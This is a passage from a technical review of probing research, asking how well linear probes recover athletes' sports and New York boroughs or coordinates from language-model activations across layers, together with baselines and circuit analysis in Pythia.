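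Kantamneni and colleagues don't report separate scores for football and baseball. Their basketball scores come from a table of 60 randomly chosen datasets, which doesn't include the other two sports. Their plots cover every dataset but don't give individual values. One sport can be easier to identify than another, and the basketball score would still be high if the model represented basketball clearly but confused football with baseball. Still, it is reasonable to expect similar results for the other two sports, because the probe has to separate basketball players from other athletes, and much of the same information should identify the other athletes' sports.

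In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project by Kantamneni and Engels, a reader objected to using one layer for all 113 datasets. The reader argued that a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers, and proposed trying every method at a range of layers. The person who replied agreed in principle but expected little difference. The objection matters little for basketball. Layer 20 is about halfway through Gemma 2 9B, well after the rise that Guo and colleagues found in the same model, and an AUC of 0.995 leaves almost no room for improvement.

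Because the basketball score was measured only at layer 20, it cannot show at which layer the sport first became readable. The sport could have become readable at layer 3 or layer 19, and the result at layer 20 would look the same. For Gemma 2 9B, all the evidence about timing comes from the filtered athletes, so it would not show whether the model takes more layers to identify obscure players.

### Newer models

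There appears to be no published score for an athlete's sport in a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work averages results over the whole collection of 113 datasets. Wizwand's *Probing on 113 binary tasks (val)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists average AUCs from February 2026 of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.92 for a 1-billion-parameter one. These figures seem to come from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which trains a second network to model a language model's activations and probes that second network's neurons.

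Averages over 113 datasets are a poor guide to how well a probe can read an athlete's sport. In Kantamneni and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of probe scored 0.995 on basketball but only 0.618 on medical texts about digestive diseases. A model could get considerably better or worse on athletes without changing the average much.

The shape of the curve may also differ in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares models by blocking parts of their early layers and measuring how much worse they recall facts. In Llama 3.1 8B and most of the GPT models it covers, blocking the early MLP layers hurt recall most. In Llama 3.2 3B and most of Alibaba's Qwen models, blocking the early attention layers hurt it most. Early layers were important in every case, so the sport may well become readable early in Qwen too. But the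 facts tested were not specifically about athletes, and a drop in recall after blocking a layer does not show at which layer a probe could first read the answer.

Anyone with access to a newer open model could fill this gap fairly easily. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package saves the results for each dataset in a separate file, so a run at every layer would give curves for all three sports. Basketball already scores 0.995 in a model from 2024, so a high final score would not be very informative. It would be more useful to learn at which layer the score rises and how that differs between famous and obscure athletes.

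## How well the borough of a New York place can be read at each layer

Probes do much worse on places in New York than on athletes. In Gemma 2 9B, logistic regression on the final token of the name reaches an AUC of 0.995 for basketball and 0.780 for Manhattan at the same layer. The Manhattan probe ranks a Manhattan place above a place from another borough in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for latitude and longitude also do far worse on New York than on the United States or the world. Much of the gap is probably because the New York places are obscure.

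### A list from city agencies

Gurnee and Tegmark took their New York names from the city's list of places. According to its NYC Open Data catalogue page, *CommonPlace*, the list compiles what different city agencies consider a common place or point of interest. An agency can have good reason to list a building that hardly anyone writes about. The 19,838 names include "Trump International Hotel" but also "Borden Avenue Bridge". Each entry has a latitude, a longitude and a borough.

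The world dataset has 39,585 names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and the US dataset has 29,997, such as "Fenway Park". Gurnee and Tegmark removed places that few people read about from both datasets, and cities with fewer than 500 people from the US one, but they don't describe a similar filter for the New York dataset. A model has probably seen Los Angeles mentioned in a huge number of texts, but may have seen the Borden Avenue Bridge in only a few.

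Some New York names would be hard to place even for a well-informed person. The city numbers its public schools separately in each borough, so several boroughs have a PS 18. In "PS 18 JOHN G WHITTIER", only the person's name distinguishes the Staten Island school from the others. Whittier was a poet from Massachusetts, so knowing who he was doesn't help identify the borough.

### Coordinates in three sizes of Llama 2

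Gurnee and Tegmark trained ridge regression probes for latitude and longitude at every layer of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows R² on test places at 60% of each model's depth. The last column shows R² for their nonlinear probe, a network with 256 neurons.

| Model | World | United States | New York | New York, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
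| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

Even the best New York score, 0.359, is only a modest improvement on placing every name at the average position of all New York places. The probe's typical error is still 80% of the error that method would give, because the square root of 1 − 0.359 is 0.80. The corresponding figure for the world map is 30%.

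The same error in kilometres lowers R² more for a city than for a world map, but this only partly explains New York's lower score. Proximity error, which does not depend on kilometres, is also highest for New York and lowest for the world. In the 70B model it is 0.262 for New York, 0.121 for the United States and 0.071 for the world.

The choice of coordinates probably does not matter either. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori notes that a globe is sometimes more useful than an atlas, for instance for thinking about distances, and trains probes to predict a landmark's x, y and z coordinates on a globe instead of its latitude and longitude. The two systems differ a great deal on the scale of the world, but within one city the Earth's surface is almost flat. There, x, y and z are very nearly weighted sums of latitude and longitude, so a linear probe that can predict one set can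 predict the other.

Larger models do better on all three maps. Gurnee and Tegmark single out New York, where they report that the largest model's R² is nearly twice that of the smaller ones, and suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. At 60% depth the ratio is lower, about 1.6 compared with the 7B model and 1.5 compared with the 13B model. The improvement also looks less special when measured by the remaining error, because a low R² can double and still leave much of the variation unexplained. Going from 7B to 70B removes 18% of the unexplained variation for New York, 25% for the world and 32% for the United States.

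The nonlinear probe's lower scores for New York are only weak evidence that a nonlinear function can extract no further location information. The probe may have overfitted. For the 70B model, it has 8,192 inputs and 256 neurons, which gives it more than two million weights, but it was trained on fewer than 20,000 places. The gap between the two probes is also widest for this model, which is consistent with overfitting.

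### The rise through the layers

In all three models, R² rises smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. The models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so the plateau starts near layers 16, 20 and 40, respectively.

Scores for athletes' sports rose mainly in layers 2 to 8 of the models tested, much earlier than scores for places. This doesn't necessarily mean that models look up places more slowly, because a sport probe's accuracy stops improving once the right sport has the highest score, while R² for places keeps improving as a prediction moves from the right borough towards the right street. The sport and place results also come from different models, and Llama 2 has no published curve for sports to compare with its curve for places.

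The sport probes did not settle whether a lookup takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of the model's depth. The curves for the coordinates of places begin to plateau about halfway through both a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one. This favours a fixed share of depth, at least for locations and within one family of models.

### Words in front of the name

Asking for a place's location in the prompt hardly changes what a probe can read at the place's name. One of the prompts Gurnee and Tegmark tried also mentioned New York City, because a name such as "City Hall" could belong to many cities, but this made little difference. If the New York scores were low mainly because the model confused places with namesakes elsewhere, mentioning the city should have raised them noticeably.

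The result fits how these models learn. The text after a place's name could involve any fact about the place, so training favours a vector at the name that is useful for any continuation.

The random tokens may have lowered the scores because they were different for each name. Attention heads probably carry traces of the preceding words to the end of the name. If the words are the same every time, as in a question about latitude, they shift all the activations in a similar way and the probe can allow for that, but traces of words that change from name to name become noise.

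Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that capital letters, which did less damage, interfere with the early step where the model joins a name's tokens into one unit.

### Three boroughs as yes-or-no tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues turned the New York dataset into three tasks, one each for Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. Queens and Staten Island have no task, but their places can appear as negative examples, as the Whittier school does for Manhattan. They also built tasks for US states, US time zones and countries from the other two place datasets. The table gives AUCs for five of these tasks at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, first for logistic regression on the last token and then for the probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

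| Task | Last token | All tokens, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| In Texas | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| In the Eastern time zone | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| In the Central time zone | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| In Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 |

Manhattan has by far the lowest score on the last token, and it is the only task on which reading every token helps. For the larger regions, the last token of a place's name holds whatever the model has computed about the place, but for New York places, earlier tokens hold useful information that the last one lacks, perhaps only a revealing word such as "INWOOD". The probe that joins a 20-number summary of each token scored only 0.755 on Manhattan, possibly because the summaries omit that information.

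The Texas score may be partly due to place names that include the state. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read activations at the name of a state. The US dataset took its structures and natural places from the world dataset, so some of its names probably contain their state, and attention heads can carry that information to the end of the name.

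Of the three borough tasks, only Manhattan is among the 60 for which Kantamneni and colleagues print individual scores. They also tested whether sparse autoencoders help under difficult conditions by training on 2 to 1,024 examples from each dataset, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. They found no improvement on average. They plot the results for single datasets but don't give separate figures for the boroughs.

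Of these conditions, the number of training examples probably matters most for boroughs. Flipped labels are unlikely because the labels come from the city's records of where each place is, and AUC does not depend directly on how common Manhattan places are in the test set. But a probe with about 3,500 weights is hard to fit well on at most 1,024 names when the signal is weak, and the full dataset has 19 times as many names. Training on more of them could noticeably improve the Manhattan score, whereas the basketball score had almost no room to improve.

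Layer 20 in Gemma may not be the best layer for boroughs. It was chosen because it had the highest average score across all 113 datasets, and the three borough tasks barely affect that average. If the Manhattan AUC were 0.1 higher at another layer, the average there would rise by less than 0.001. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 had the highest average by only a slim margin. Both layers are about halfway through their models, where the coordinate scores level off in Llama 2, so there is some reason to expect borough scores at these layers to be close to their best. Confirming this would take a layer-by-layer curve for boroughs in Gemma.

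### From coordinates to boroughs

A place's coordinates determine its borough, so it might seem that a model with good coordinates must also score well on a linear probe for Manhattan. This does not follow. Suppose that an activation contained nothing about location except latitude and longitude, each along its own direction. The probe's score would then be

s = a · latitude + c · longitude + b,

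and the places with s above zero would all lie on one side of a straight line on the map.

No straight line separates Manhattan from the other boroughs, because Manhattan lies inside a triangle whose corners are Riverdale in the north-western Bronx, the north-western corner of Staten Island and Kennedy Airport in Queens. A line along the East River, for example, puts Brooklyn and Queens on the far side but leaves Staten Island on Manhattan's side. The linear score s at any point inside the triangle is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If s is below zero at all three corners, as it should be for places outside Manhattan, it is also below zero throughout Manhattan.

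Such a probe could still get a respectable AUC. Suppose that 70% of the places outside Manhattan are in Brooklyn and Queens, 20% in the Bronx and 10% on Staten Island. A score that increases towards the north-west would put most of Manhattan above Brooklyn and Queens and roughly level with the Bronx. Most of Staten Island would also score below Manhattan, because it is west of Manhattan but even further south. If this ordering held perfectly, the AUC would be 0.7 + 0.1 + ½ × 0.2, or 0.9. The shares are invented, but they suggest that a probe with only exact coordinates could do clearly better than the 0.780 measured in Gemma. The limits of a straight line can therefore explain only part of the shortfall. For many places, the probe probably cannot recover an accurate location from the final token.

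A real activation has thousands of entries, so it can hold much more than two coordinates, and the time zones suggest that probes use this extra information. The Central zone lies between the Eastern zone and the Mountain and Pacific zones, so a single cut by longitude can't separate it from its neighbours on both sides. The Eastern zone is at the edge of the map and needs only one cut. Yet the two have nearly the same AUC, 0.944 and 0.952, so the probe for the Central zone must be using something besides longitude, perhaps which state a place is in.

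Some of what a probe uses may not be spatial. If hotels are more common in Manhattan than elsewhere, a direction that represents hotels will raise a Manhattan probe's score, even though it carries no information about where any particular hotel is. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several directions along which the activations varied most separated the different kinds of place in a dataset.

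A probe could score well on coordinates from the borough alone, by putting each place at the centre of its borough. On a rough estimate from a map, borough centres typically lie 9 kilometres north or south of the city's average position, and places typically lie 4.5 kilometres north or south of their borough's centre. The probe's R² for latitude would then be about 9² / (9² + 4.5²), or 0.8, and a similar estimate for longitude gives slightly more.

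Llama 2 70B's score of 0.359 is less than half of that. A probe would get about the same score if it identified the borough of 45% of the places and put all the others at the average position. In practice, the probe surely locates many places approximately. But for many of these names, a linear probe seems unable to recover even the borough from the final token, let alone the street or neighbourhood.

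### Learning which functions of location are readable

Latitude, longitude and "in Manhattan" are three functions of location, and an experimenter has to choose one before training an ordinary probe. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method called the Manifold Probe that learns the functions from the data. It assumes that the activation for a place is a sum,

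x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where z is the place's location, φ(z) is what the location contributes, and η(ξ) is the contribution of everything else about the place. As z moves across the map, φ(z) moves across a surface, the manifold, which can bend through many dimensions of the activation space.

The first stage looks for a function of location, f, together with weights w and a constant b that predict it from the activations. It minimises

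Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f).

In ridge regression, the target is fixed and only w and b can change. Here f can change too. The term J(f) penalises functions that bend sharply, so f cannot fit the training places one by one. Modell also requires f to have an average of zero and an average square of one over the training places. This rules out a function that is zero everywhere, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The method finds the most predictable function first, then the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Modell builds the functions from smooth pieces laid out on a grid, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution once the two penalties are set.

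The second stage finds how the activations change along with each function. For the k-th function, an ordinary regression gives the direction uₖ in which the activation moves, on average, when fₖ increases by one. Adding these up gives an estimate of the surface:

φ(z) ≈ u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

A linear probe that can read several functions can also read any weighted sum of them, which is how a borough in the middle of the map can become readable. For example, if the activations contained the squared distance from Midtown as well as latitude and longitude, the probe's boundary could be a circle around Midtown instead of a straight line. Manhattan is long and narrow, so a good fit would take a few more functions.

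Modell applied the method to 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's US places in Llama 2 7B, half for training and half for testing. The most readable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, and at every layer three functions were considerably more readable than the rest. At layer 16, Modell recombined the first 32 functions so that each was close to zero over most of the map, and many of the new functions picked out a single state. A linear probe can therefore approximately separate many states from the rest of the country, which fits the score of 0.997 for Texas in Gemma.

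Probe scores for the learned functions rise through the first half of the layers and then level off, as they do for latitude and longitude. So the coordinate scores do not rise slowly only because latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a probe.

It is less clear whether the state-shaped functions come from a smooth internal map with many bends or from a separate feature for each state, with no underlying map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something in between, a mesh of reference points at several scales. In their view, larger models would add finer levels, such as the neighbourhoods of a city. A small model might then have features for states but none for boroughs.

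Modell did not run the method on New York. The method needs many more training examples than the activation has entries, but half of the New York list would be 9,919 places, more than the 8,690 or so used for the United States. The sum also assumes that a place's location is independent of everything else about it, which could cause more trouble. If hotels cluster in Manhattan, for example, the method could count a feature for hotels as part of the model's map of the city.

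## Word associations and other explanations of a high probe score

A probe for Manhattan can score higher by detecting hotels. It can also use words in the name, general associations between words, or membership of a group whose position it learns from its labels, or it may simply memorise its training examples. These explanations are weak for athletes' sports, but clues in the name could account for much of the score for boroughs.

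### Clues in the name

Many place names include the name of a neighbourhood, a street or the borough itself. Even a school's number can help slightly, since a number higher than any on Staten Island rules out that borough. Athletes' names give weaker hints. Spanish surnames are more common in baseball than in American football, and a model that has learned only about Stephen Curry might classify any other athlete named Curry as a basketball player.

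Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, measured how far clues in names helped BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered Italian. BERT may have guessed from the names, so its correct answer for Marais is poor evidence that it knew anything about him.

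They then removed the easy questions from LAMA, a standard set of factual questions. The first filter deleted every question whose answer appears in the entity's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. The second applied to questions about people. For Jean Marais, for example, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, then did the same for "Marais", and deleted the question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three for either name. BERT's share of correct answers fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists similar drops for six other models, all designed to hold more facts than BERT.

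Both filters would be easy to adapt. For boroughs, an experimenter could delete every name that contains a borough, a neighbourhood or a well-known street. For athletes, the experimenter could ask the model which sport has many players called Butler, for example, and delete any Butler who plays that sport. The second filter would delete too much, because a model may connect "Jordan" with basketball only because it knows about Michael Jordan, and the filter would then delete him. But a high score on the remaining names would be hard to explain by clues in the names.

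Another check is to train the probe on token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. At the final token, "Michael Jordan" and "Cam Jordan", an American football player, then have exactly the same vector, so no probe can separate them. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens brings the first names back, but a linear probe on the average can only add up separate contributions from each word. Consider four athletes:

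| | Jordan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | basketball | American football |
| Cam | American football | basketball |

Suppose each word in a name makes a contribution s, and a name is classified as a basketball player's when its contributions add up to more than a threshold t. Michael Jordan and Cam Thomas are basketball players, so s(Michael) + s(Jordan) > t and s(Cam) + s(Thomas) > t, which means the four contributions must add up to more than 2t. Michael Thomas and Cam Jordan are football players, so the same four contributions must add up to less than 2t. Both can't be true, so no choice of contributions classifies all four names correctly. A model has to combine the parts of the name first, and a score that depends on this combination can't come from separate word clues.

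The layer curves suggest that athletes' scores depend on how the model processes the name, and not mainly on the probe recognising surnames. In Pythia 2.8B, the sport was hard to read until several layers had processed the name. In Llama 3 8B, the sport becomes readable in the early layers, the same layers where information about the name's tokens fades from its last position. If the probe were mainly recognising surnames, it should do worse as the surname becomes harder to recover.

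The evidence for boroughs, by contrast, suggests word associations. The Manhattan score in Gemma 2 9B rose when the probe could read every token, as one would expect if it were picking out revealing words. A probe on averaged token embeddings might match the AUC of 0.780 from the last token alone. No one appears to have published this baseline for the borough tasks, and until someone runs it, the Manhattan score is weak evidence that the model knows where individual places are.

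Clues can also come from punctuation, spacing or abbreviations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of their datasets, which asks whether a person or an AI wrote a text, was partly solvable from the last character, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The New York list could contain similar quirks, for instance if a city agency that works mainly in one borough abbreviates names in its own way.

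### What static word vectors can predict

A name without an obvious clue may still contain words that tend to occur near words that reveal the answer. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of a probe's success such associations could explain. He kept Gurnee and Tegmark's training and test sets of world places and also used ridge regression for the probe, but he replaced the language model's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. Each place's vector was the average of the vectors of the words in its name.

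GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText embeddings gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama 2 probes. So averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, explain more than half as much variation as the Llama 2 probes.

Barenholtz also looked for words that such a probe could rely on. The name vectors of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Text about Mumbai or Nairobi follows British spelling more often than text about Denver does, so spelling can indicate longitude even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

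Llama's advantage over the static vectors depends on what its layers do with the tokens in a name. In Llama 2 7B, averaging the input embeddings of all the tokens gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors.

The layers can, among other things, identify which place the name refers to. To separate this from everything else the layers do, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The articles on Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, have different vectors, although their names share a word. The table compares scores on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

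| Input to the probe | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, so placing a few places on the wrong continent can lower it as much as many small errors. Pythia presumably locates most places better but makes some very large mistakes, perhaps by confusing places with similar names. The article vectors can't make that kind of mistake, because the experimenter supplies the right article. Barenholtz acknowledges this advantage, and that the vectors come from Wikipedia,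 which is also the source of the place list. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the entity is known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

Most of Llama's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 7B and 0.06 for GloVe, so Llama orders places better than GloVe but still poorly.

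In a further test, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country. The R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe on what was left still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the information from static word vectors as well lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's activations therefore contain some finer information about location that neither country membership nor these particular word vectors explain, at least linearly.

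Barenholtz didn't test New York places or athletes' sports, and there appears to be no published comparison of the same kind for either. The nearest evidence for sports is in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (Runge and Hovy, 2020), which compares eight ways of representing an entity as a vector. One task was to predict from the vector whether a given word occurs in texts about the entity. The words that probes predicted best included "nhl" (National Hockey League) and "pitcher", so vectors based on text about an entity carry a good deal of information about sport. But the eight methods learned from Wikipedia pages, links and the text around mentions, so the result doesn't show how well a probe could predict Jimmy Butler's sport from the words "Jimmy" and "Butler" alone.

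For athletes, the average of the static vectors for the words in a name should do poorly, while the static vector of the athlete's article, which links to teams and teammates, should identify the sport almost perfectly. Many of the New York places are too obscure to have an article. Telling boroughs apart also requires finer distinctions than those within countries, which no representation captured well. Predictions from averaged word vectors would probably depend heavily on neighbourhood names.

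Runge and Hovy also found that information about an entity's type can inflate scores on other tasks. To test whether vectors contain a particular relation between two entities, they made false examples by swapping in another entity of the same type where they could. Otherwise a probe could reject a false pair just by detecting a person in place of a city. The same precaution would be useful for boroughs. If a probe had to rank Manhattan schools only against schools elsewhere, detecting hotels would not improve its score.

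### Leaving out whole regions

A coordinate probe may also have learned from its labels where each country or borough is. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training a probe on data that left out every place in one country, US state or New York borough, then applying it to those places. If the model had only a separate feature for each borough, a probe trained without the Bronx would have no basis for predicting where it is.

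They scored the results by proximity error, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better. The last column of this table gives the share of the improvement over chance that remained when the block was left out.

| Model and dataset | Block in training | Block left out | Improvement that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, world | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B, United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
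| Llama 2 70B, New York | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B, New York | 0.319 | 0.470 | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, New York | 0.331 | 0.473 | 16% |

Gurnee and Tegmark describe the results as clearly better than random, which is fair for countries and states. But when a borough was left out, the two smaller models scored close to chance. The test is also harder for New York, because leaving out one of five boroughs removes far more of the map than leaving out one country.

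In this respect, boroughs are more like continents, which Barenholtz left out of the training data one at a time. For Llama 2 7B, R² fell from 0.89 on a random split to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than predicting the average position every time. The static vectors failed too. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples from the western half of the map and has to extrapolate across an ocean. Its median error in longitude was over 150 degrees.

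The two sets of results are compatible. Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show that the probe generally put held-out countries and states in the right direction but not in the right place. This improves proximity error somewhat, but R² can still be negative. They take this pattern as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert to latitude and longitude. They also say the pattern doesn't rule out a hierarchy of membership features that cut across borders, such as one for the Alps or the Middle East.

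Another of their tests left out entire categories of places. For New York, the 70B model's error rose only from 0.266 to 0.322, so about three quarters of the improvement over chance remained. A probe that relied mainly on where hotels or churches tend to be should have lost much more.

This problem doesn't affect a yes-or-no borough probe, because the probe is meant to detect group membership. An experimenter also can't leave all of Manhattan out of the training data for a Manhattan probe, which needs positive examples. But the same problem can arise with smaller groups, such as neighbourhoods. The model might have features for Harlem and Chelsea but none for Manhattan, and the probe could learn from its labels which neighbourhood features to add up. Likewise, a sport probe could learn that the Lakers and the Bulls play basketball, even if the model represented only athletes' teams. An experimenter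 could test for this by leaving whole neighbourhoods or teams out of the training data.

For sports, the Google DeepMind team computed a probe from Pythia's weights without using labels. The probe can't have learned which teams play basketball, so it partly addresses the concern that a high score reflects what a probe learned from labels.

### Random labels and untrained models

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how far a probe could have learned the task by itself. They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus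 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

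A control task of this kind works only because words recur. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can't do better than chance on test words that were missing from the training text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) bases a criticism on this: a simple table that stores each training word with its tag, and guesses the most common tag for new words, would solve the control task about as well as anything could.

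An athlete's name normally occurs once in the dataset. If an experimenter assigned each athlete one of three sports at random, no probe, however large, could predict the sports of unseen athletes more than a third of the time on average. The control score would therefore always be at chance, and selectivity would give no information beyond the ordinary test score. For facts about individuals, keeping the test names out of training already largely prevents the memorization that control tasks detect in probes for grammar.

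Different sites can share part of a name, so a more useful control would assign random labels to words. For example, it could label every site with "Inwood" in its name as Brooklyn and every site with "Harlem" as the Bronx. If a probe could predict these false boroughs for unseen sites, it could also have learned the real ones by associating words with boroughs.

The score on such a control would need careful interpretation, because it depends on the activations as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a random-tag task on a model with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it compared. The score depends in particular on how easily the probe can tell words apart, which can change between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer than in its second, but selectivity was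 clearly higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer keeps the identity of each word more accessible.

An untrained model is also a useful baseline. Its activations still differ from name to name, so a probe can exploit repeated words, but the model has not been trained on any text about Inwood or Jimmy Butler. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained models, training on text has contributed nothing to the score. Comparing probe scores on the untrained model and the trained token embeddings would show what the model has learned about individual tokens, and comparing scores on the embeddings and a middle layer would show what combining the tokens adds. There appear to be no published scores from untrained models for athletes' sports or New York boroughs. For sports, a probe on an untrained model is unlikely to come close to 0.995.

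### Knowing a fact and having a map

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They claim to have found only some basic ingredients of a world model. Earlier researchers had recovered city locations from word embeddings, but Gurnee and Tegmark objected that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

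Barenholtz answers that objection by running the embeddings on their own places. He concludes only that a high score on held-out places can't by itself distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack a model of the world. The largest language model he tested had 7 billion parameters, and he leaves out causal tests, in which an experimenter changes an activation and observes the output. His case is convincing for coordinates, because a map should support ordering places within a country and at least a reasonable guess about a missing region, and probes do badly at both.

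The argument is much weaker for the question of whether a model knows that Jimmy Butler plays basketball. A language model can learn this only from text, where the fact mostly appears as an association between his name and words such as "NBA" and "rebounds". If the model connects basketball with the whole name, and not just with "Jimmy" or "Butler", that association is a large part of knowing the fact.

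Poerner and colleagues provide some support for this view. They converted static Wikipedia2Vec vectors into a form that BERT could take as input and used them in place of entity names. BERT then named French as Daniel Ceccaldi's language. It scored 29.1% on all the questions and 28.2% after both filters, so its score hardly depended on names that hint at the answer. The vectors contained only associations, but they were enough for BERT to answer questions it got wrong when it saw only the name.

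An association with basketball is less specific than the fact that someone plays it. Spike Lee, a film director, is strongly associated with the New York Knicks because he attends many of their games. The basketball dataset contains only athletes, so a probe can score 0.995 on it without distinguishing players from famous fans, coaches or commentators. Adding such people as negative examples would show whether the activation holds the fact that someone plays basketball.

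For boroughs, the best test cases are places whose name or location suggests the wrong answer. Manhattan Beach is a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, so a probe that relies on the words in the name would put it in the wrong borough. Marble Hill is harder because it officially belongs to Manhattan but lies on the Bronx side of the Harlem River. A probe that relies on either its location or the words that appear near its name in text would tend to put it in the Bronx.

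## How the model gets from an athlete's name to a sport

To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", connect the full name with basketball, and make that answer available at the last token, "of". In Pythia 2.8B, the Google DeepMind team found three groups of components that carry out these steps in order. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its final token. MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport at that token. Later attention heads, mainly head 20 of layer 16, move the sport to "of".

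The team worked backwards from the answer because it had to know what information the later heads read before it could test which layers supplied that information. The evidence is easiest to follow in the same order.

### From the name to the answer

The team found the important heads by path patching, which swaps one component's contribution along a single route through the model. For example, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt about Tim Duncan, a basketball player, and another about George Brett, a baseball player, and saves a head's output at "of" from the Brett run. In the Duncan run, the experimenter replaces the head's own output with the saved one in the sum that reaches the unembedding, while all later layers still receive the original. Any change in the final scores is the head's direct effect.

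The team measured the score of the first athlete's sport minus the score of the second's. If c is the head's output for Duncan, c′ its output for Brett, and u a token's unembedding vector, the swap changes this difference by

(u_basketball − u_baseball) · (c′ − c),

leaving out normalisation. Suppose the head adds 3 to basketball and 1 to baseball for Duncan, and the reverse for Brett. The swap then lowers the difference by 4. But a component that adds 2 to every sport for every athlete shows no effect in this test, even if the model would not name a sport without it.

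Fairly few components had a noticeable direct effect. At the token "of", the six most influential heads attend mostly to the final name token. Otherwise they tend to attend to the start marker or a line break, where heads often attend by default. Their output favours the right sport without further processing, so the vector at the final name token must already contain the sport before these heads read it.

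The team then patched the inputs to these heads, one name-token component at a time. The second to sixth heads depended heavily on what head 20 of layer 16 had written at the name token. At "of", that head copies the sport to the answer position. It also acts at the name token, where it typically attends to that same token and writes the sport back into the stream for heads in later layers to read. Its input comes largely from MLP layers at the name token. Because so much of the information about the sport passes through this head, a probe made from its weights could do almost as well as the full model.

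Some of the other heads matter for only some athletes. Head 24 of layer 19 is consistently important only for baseball players, and head 17 of layer 22 only for basketball players and some baseball players.

### From separate tokens to one athlete

Attention heads have to move information from the earlier tokens of a name to its last token. They could finish this before the model starts looking up the sport, or the two processes could alternate over many layers.

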